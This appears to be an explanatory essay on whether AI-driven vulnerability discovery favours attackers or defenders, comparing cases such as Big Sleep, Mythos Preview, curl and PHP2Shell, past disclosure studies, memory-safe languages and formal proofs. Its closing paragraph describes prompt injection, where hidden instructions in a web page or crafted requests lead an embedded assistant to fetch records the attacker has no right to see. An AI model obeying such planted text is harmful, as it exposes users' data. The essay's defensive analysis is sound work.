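Comparing individual cases gives some clues about why some AI discoveries protected users while others ended in attacks. Counts of exploited flaws show only what attackers have done so far.

### Seven cases compared

DARPA's contest is not in the table because its organisers planted most of the flaws.

| Case | Who found the flaw | What confirmed it | Who had to fix it | How fast the fix reached users | Use by attackers |
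|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 2024 | Google's Big Sleep | A crash | SQLite's developers | Same day, before release | None known |
| Firefox 150 | Mozilla, with Mythos Preview | Test cases that made Firefox fail | Mozilla's paid staff | Median of 19 days in one sample, then automatic | None known at release |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | Anthropic's models | Outside firms, for some reports | Maintainers, often unpaid | 12% of reported bugs patched by November | One of 126 CVEs by the end of June |
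| curl's high-severity flaw | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | curl's security team | The same team | Release moved forward by two weeks | Judged very unlikely |
| PHP2Shell | Researchers using AI | A working exploit | PHP's small team | 71 days, and never for old versions | Attacks on decoys, no confirmed victims by October 26 |
| BeyondTrust | Hacktron's AI agent | The company accepted it | BeyondTrust | Before the announcement for hosted customers, by hand for others | Within four days |
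| MONAI Label | Attackers' agents | The attack worked | Its developers | No fix existed at the time | Yes |

Automatic updates helped BeyondTrust's hosted customers, and paid staff seem to matter too. More than 100 people contributed to Firefox's fixes in the spring, while curl's security team of seven had to stop taking reports for a month. But money is not enough without control of the code. Mozilla controls Firefox's code, but Anthropic had to wait for the maintainers of the projects it scanned, even though it is far richer than most of them.

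Some flaws are also much harder to exploit than others, which probably protected many PHP sites. But seven cases are too few to separate these causes, because well-funded projects also tend to have automatic updates and control over their code. The table also probably makes defenders look more successful than they are, because companies publish the flaws they fix, while attackers keep the ones they find secret.

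### What favours defenders

A software company has its product's source code and a set of tests, while an attacker may have neither, and people who expect defenders to win often cite this advantage. Defenders of open-source software don't have it, because attackers can download the code and tests too. For other software, the advantage is shrinking. Guo and colleagues expect AI to get better at working out what a compiled program does, and Mythos Preview has already built eight Windows exploits without Microsoft's source code. Defenders still need the tests to check that a fix hasn't broken anything.

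Searching code before release is a stronger advantage for defenders, because it creates no patch gap. But it helps only with new code, and most programs contain a lot of old code. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system by Ozment and Schechter, found that 61% of the system's lines of code had not changed in seven and a half years.

Finally, defenders need to fix each bug only once. A correct fix permanently removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, so defenders' work adds up over the years, while an attacker's exploit becomes less useful as people update. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on fixes being correct and installed. One of PHP's November flaws existed because the October fix was incomplete, and a single fix may need millions of separate installations.

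### What favours attackers

An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. This is true of a neglected program such as MONAI Label, where one flaw was enough to take over a server. It is less true of a browser, where an attacker usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Guo and colleagues note that large organisations can afford several layers of defence, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others.

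Attackers can also tolerate failure, since a faulty exploit harms an attacker far less than a faulty patch harms a defender. Guo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to systems that detect attacks, where a false alarm may block legitimate work and a missed attack lets the intruder in. A defender therefore needs a more reliable model than an attacker does, and may have to wait longer before trusting one.

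Zhuo and colleagues think this tolerance will change who gets attacked. Skilled attackers have had limited time, so they have concentrated on widely used software and valuable victims. As a made-up example, suppose a small clinic's data is worth $500 to a criminal, and breaking in would take $5,000 of a human expert's time. The clinic is safe even if its security is poor. If an agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $200 on average, and the clinic becomes a profitable target. Attackers may then use weakly protected organisations like this one to reach others connected to them.

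Old systems give attackers a third advantage, which they can exploit without better AI. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install fixes, and say many old systems never get them.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Guo and colleagues concluded that attackers would probably gain more than defenders at first. They argued that attackers can tolerate failure, that fixes are installed slowly, and that almost any tool built for defenders can also help attackers. For example, a program that looks for weaknesses in a company's network shows an intruder where to get in, and even an agent that installs patches automatically could install malicious software instead.

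They expected well-funded attackers to benefit first and small organisations to benefit least, because small organisations lack the staff to install fixes quickly. They thought the balance might later move towards defenders, who could get early access to new models, automate their patching and prove parts of their software correct. Better law enforcement could also make attacks riskier for attackers.

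Some of the evidence behind this forecast is out of date. Guo and colleagues found little real-world use of AI to repair software, but companies now use Claude Security and similar tools to patch their own code. The forecast's point about the slow installation of patches is less dated.

Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, also feared that AI might give attackers a decisive advantage. But it described four overlapping phases in which defenders might benefit:

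1. AI lets many more people do vulnerability research and frees experts for harder problems.
2. Companies turn this research into a routine operation with its own tools and staff, which the essay calls "VulnOps".
3. Developers build the search into their work, so that agents find and patch flaws before release.
4. Organisations find and patch flaws in the software they use, without waiting for its maker.

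The essay describes all of this as speculation, but the first two phases have clearly begun. Google's daily checks of new Chrome code are an example of the third. The fourth would help most with slow vendors and abandoned products, but it is the riskiest, because agents' patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, and a customer usually knows a program less well than its maker does. The essay also raises the question of who would be liable if a customer's own patch caused damage.

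### Chauvin's case that defenders win after 2027

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin predicts that AI discovery will eventually favour defenders, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. Chauvin also co-wrote Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview.

The argument that AI favours defenders starts from how little of the world's software has been searched properly. When attackers and defenders each examine only a small part of the code, they seldom find the same flaws, so attackers can still use most of the ones they find. Fuzzers didn't change this because someone has to set them up for each piece of code, which left much important software largely untested. An AI model needs less preparation, so defenders can search nearly everything. If they find every flaw, attackers will have no zero-days left.

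Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Chauvin's reason is that most severe flaws are easy to recognise once someone reads the right lines. Chauvin lists exceptions, including use-after-free bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the exact timing of events).

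Those exceptions weaken the estimate, because the second PHP2Shell flaw, curl's high-severity flaw and Anthropic's first find in Firefox were all use-after-free bugs. Chauvin calls the 70% to 80% figure a best guess, and some evidence suggests it is too high. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a security company's account of a conference talk, describes a search of the Linux kernel by Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University. Their benchmark was a press report that Mythos Preview had found 479 flaws in the kernel.

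| Search of the Linux kernel | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 479 |
| University team, older GPT models | about 300 |
| The same team, with better workflows | about 600 |
| The same team, after training on known flaws | about 1,000 |

If 479 were 70% to 80% of the total, the kernel would have contained about 600 to 680 flaws, but the students found around 1,000. This doesn't refute Chauvin's estimate, which covers only severe flaws, while the students' total probably includes minor ones. But the students' count more than tripled through better use of similar models, so a fall in discoveries may only mean that people have stopped improving their methods.

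Published fixes create the difficult period because they put people who don't update at risk. Chauvin adds that attackers used to lack the time to exploit most of the available flaws. About 4,000 flaws received a critical rating in 2025, but CISA added only about 240 to its list of exploited flaws. If AI removes that time limit, attackers could exploit many more flaws that are already public.

Even Chauvin's long-term optimism covers only part of the problem. Attackers can get into a network through a careless employee or a stolen password even if the organisation's software has no flaws. Once inside, they still have to find valuable data and avoid detection, and Chauvin expects agents to help them with this for a long time.

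### Illustration: five bugs and two searches

A small calculation shows why better searching can hurt defenders before it helps them. In it, attackers and defenders separately search a program with five bugs, and each side has the same probability p of finding any given bug. Defenders correctly fix every bug they find, and every user installs the fixes at once. Attackers can exploit any bug they find that defenders missed, and nobody adds new bugs.

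For one bug, the chance that attackers find it and defenders miss it is p × (1 − p). The chance that this happens with at least one of the five is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))⁵. If p is 0.5, there is a 25% chance that only attackers find a given bug. The chance that this happens with none of the five is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so the chance that it happens with at least one is about 76%.

The first column of results below uses these assumptions. The second assumes that the computer's owner never installs fixes and that attackers can turn every published fix into an exploit. The third assumes that the owner installs fixes promptly, as in the first, but that attackers and defenders use similar models. For each bug, there is an 80% chance that the two sides get the same result (both find it or both miss it) and a 20% chance that their searches are independent.

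| Chance of finding each bug (p) | Everyone updates at once | Owner never updates | Both sides use similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 65% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | over 99% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 38% | over 99% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 5% | over 99% | 1% |

The danger is greatest when both sides search moderately well. If both search badly, attackers find few bugs, and if both search very well, defenders have usually fixed the bugs that attackers find. If AI raised p from 0.1 to 0.5 for both sides, users who update promptly would face twice the risk, and their risk would not fall back to its original level until p reached 0.9.

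Defenders' searching never benefits people who don't update. If p is 0.1 and defenders don't search, attackers have a 41% chance of finding at least one bug. If defenders do search, the risk falls only to 38% for people who update and rises to 65% for people who don't. If p is 0.9, searching is far more useful to people who update, because it cuts their risk from almost 100% to 38%.

Defenders benefit when attackers use models similar to theirs, because attackers are then less likely to find something defenders have missed. Attackers can try to avoid this overlap. Chauvin notes that they already look in code that fuzzers are known not to cover, and they could also use a different model or concentrate on unusual parts of a program.

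A difference in skill also matters. If defenders find each bug with a probability of 0.9 and attackers with 0.5, and they search independently, attackers have a 23% chance of finding at least one bug that defenders miss. If attackers have the better model and the probabilities are reversed, that chance rises to 95%. This is why a head start like Project Glasswing's is valuable while it lasts.

The result also depends on there being only five bugs. With 500 bugs, and each side having a 0.99 chance of finding each one, attackers would almost certainly find at least one that defenders missed. A finite number of flaws, which Mozilla's argument relies on, is therefore not enough to favour defenders. The number also has to be small, or defenders' searches have to be nearly perfect.

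### Whether bugs run out

Researchers were arguing about the supply of bugs long before language models could find any. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether looking for flaws and publishing the fixes did any good. A flaw that a researcher finds but keeps secret causes harm only if an attacker also finds it. If the researcher reports it, any attacker can learn of it from the fix, which many users will be slow to install.

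Rescorla compared two kinds of harm. Private harm occurs while only the attackers who found a flaw can use it. Public harm occurs after publication, when any attacker can. If r is the chance that attackers would find the flaw anyway, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

r × (private harm + public harm) > public harm.

The value of r depends on how many flaws a program has. If it has very many, two people are unlikely to find the same one, removing a few makes little difference, and people should keep finding new ones at about the same rate for years. Rescorla looked at flaws reported between 1997 and 2002 and found little sign of a decline in that rate. Even with assumptions that favoured disclosure, finding half the flaws would have taken about two and a half years.

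Rescorla thought delay could be worthwhile even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually, because people generally prefer a later harm to an immediate one. The future attacks counted for 66% to 89% as much as attacks today under standard economic methods for discounting future costs.

Ozment and Schechter answered with better data, using OpenBSD's code history to work out when each of 140 flaws had appeared. Rescorla's database often gave the wrong starting date for a flaw, because people reporting flaws frequently tested only the latest version. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already there when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that people had found about two-thirds of all the flaws present at the start.

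So the supply of old flaws was shrinking, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, in a system whose developers were unusually careful about security. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so part of the fall could have come from declining interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They found that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer.

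AI has since found flaws that these studies could not count. The 27-year-old and 23-year-old OpenBSD bugs found in 2026 were already in the code before Ozment and Schechter's study ended in 2005. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone. The two Firefox totals are not strictly comparable, because Mozilla used to group many bugs under one CVE. But the jump suggests that the earlier decline happened because people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time, and that many others remained.

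### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment tried to measure rediscovery directly in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which named people who had reported flaws. Of the 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. The true rate must have been higher, because Ozment could count only people who reported a flaw while Microsoft was still working on the patch.

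In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found a rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for three years before two groups found it within days of each other.

A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND seemed to show much less overlap. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports that RAND studied more than 200 zero-days, which survived for an average of 6.9 years. Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* describes the odds of two hackers finding the same zero-day as slim. The samples may explain part of the difference. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to developers, while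 40% of the flaws in RAND's data were still secret. Flaws that many people can find are less likely to stay secret for years.

AI probably makes rediscovery more common. Ozment says that people find the same vulnerabilities partly because they use similar tools. Many people now use the same few models. The duplicate reports to curl and PHP fit this explanation, but they don't show how often rediscovery happens overall.

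Guo and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders might find different flaws even in the same code, because a model's answers vary from run to run. That would favour attackers, because defenders would spend their time fixing flaws that attackers hadn't found. Chauvin instead expects the same model to find much the same flaws for both sides. The third column of the illustration shows how much this disagreement matters. A researcher could test which view is right by giving two separate teams the same model and code, then counting how many of their findings match.

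More frequent rediscovery also changes the answer to Rescorla's question. If attackers have a 12.7% chance of finding a flaw, disclosure helps only when the private harm would be at least about seven times the public harm. If the chance is 90%, disclosure helps even when the private harm is just over a ninth of the public harm. However, AI increases the public harm, because attackers can now use a published fix to work out an attack within hours. Together, these effects make early disclosure more worthwhile when users get fixes quickly, but less so for devices that may never receive one.

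### Memory-safe languages

Developers can also reduce the supply of bugs by writing in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which would have prevented the SQLite bug, both PHP2Shell flaws and much of what Mythos Preview found in Firefox.

The benefit depends on which flaws remain in a program. Memory corruption accounted for most of the vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft and Google, but only a small share of curl's in 2026, probably because years of fuzzing had already removed many of curl's memory bugs.

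Old code is the main obstacle. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, 62% of the flaws reported over seven and a half years had been there from the start. Those flaws would have remained even if the developers had written all new code in a safe language from the first day. Rewriting the old code could remove its memory bugs, but it might introduce new logic errors and lose small corrections made over decades. A team therefore gets the most from first rewriting the parts that handle untrusted data, such as image decoders.

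### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification goes further than a safe language. A developer states exactly what a program must never do and proves mathematically that no input can make the program do it. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof.

Testing can't normally give this assurance. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A proof can cover all the inputs at once by reasoning about what they have in common.

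Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Guo and colleagues add that experts have to revise the proofs when the program changes. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. The work suits an agent because the proof checker quickly shows whether a proof is valid, without relying on the agent's judgement.

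Each proof covers only what it states. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. The proof shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. The size limit can matter, because a proof that covered tables of up to 1,000 rows would have missed one of the Firefox bugs, which appeared only in tables with more than 65,535 rows.

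A proof also covers only the rules that someone has written. The online shop from the earlier example could be proven memory-safe and still show customers each other's invoices. To prevent that, someone has to state who may see which invoice, and agents that write this rule might make the same mistake in it as in the code. People should therefore review what a proof claims, even if a machine has checked every step.

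The 123 libraries are a small part of the world's software, but a proof for a widely used library protects every program that includes it against the errors the proof rules out. It also removes those errors before attackers or defenders look for them, so nobody needs to triage reports of them.

### Whether AI-written code adds new flaws

AI also writes much of the new code that defenders will have to check. In tests cited by Guo and colleagues, leading models often wrote vulnerable code. Stronger models did so more often, apparently because they were better at completing the tasks. Researchers had designed the tasks to elicit known mistakes, and the models were from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current models make such errors in ordinary work.

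The amount of code may matter as much as its quality. Ozment and Schechter counted about 7 reported vulnerabilities per million lines in OpenBSD. If a team with that rate of flaws uses agents to write five million lines a year instead of one million, it will produce about 35 flaws a year instead of 7. It will have to remove 80% of them before release to keep the old total.

That may be possible for a company that has a capable model search every change. But a model that misunderstood a requirement when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking the code, as in the programming experiments where agents' own tests missed their mistakes. A different model or a human reviewer would help. The greater danger is software written by people who never check it, because AI lets someone with no security training build and publish a working website in an afternoon.

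Developers are also adding AI models to their products, which creates flaws that safe languages can't prevent. Guo and colleagues describe an assistant that answers questions by writing code to search a company's database. A cleverly phrased request might get it to write code that retrieves records the attacker has no right to see. In indirect prompt injection, another kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. These attacks may work even if every line of the surrounding program is correct, and the kinds of guarantees that exist for ordinary software don't yet cover the model's behaviour.
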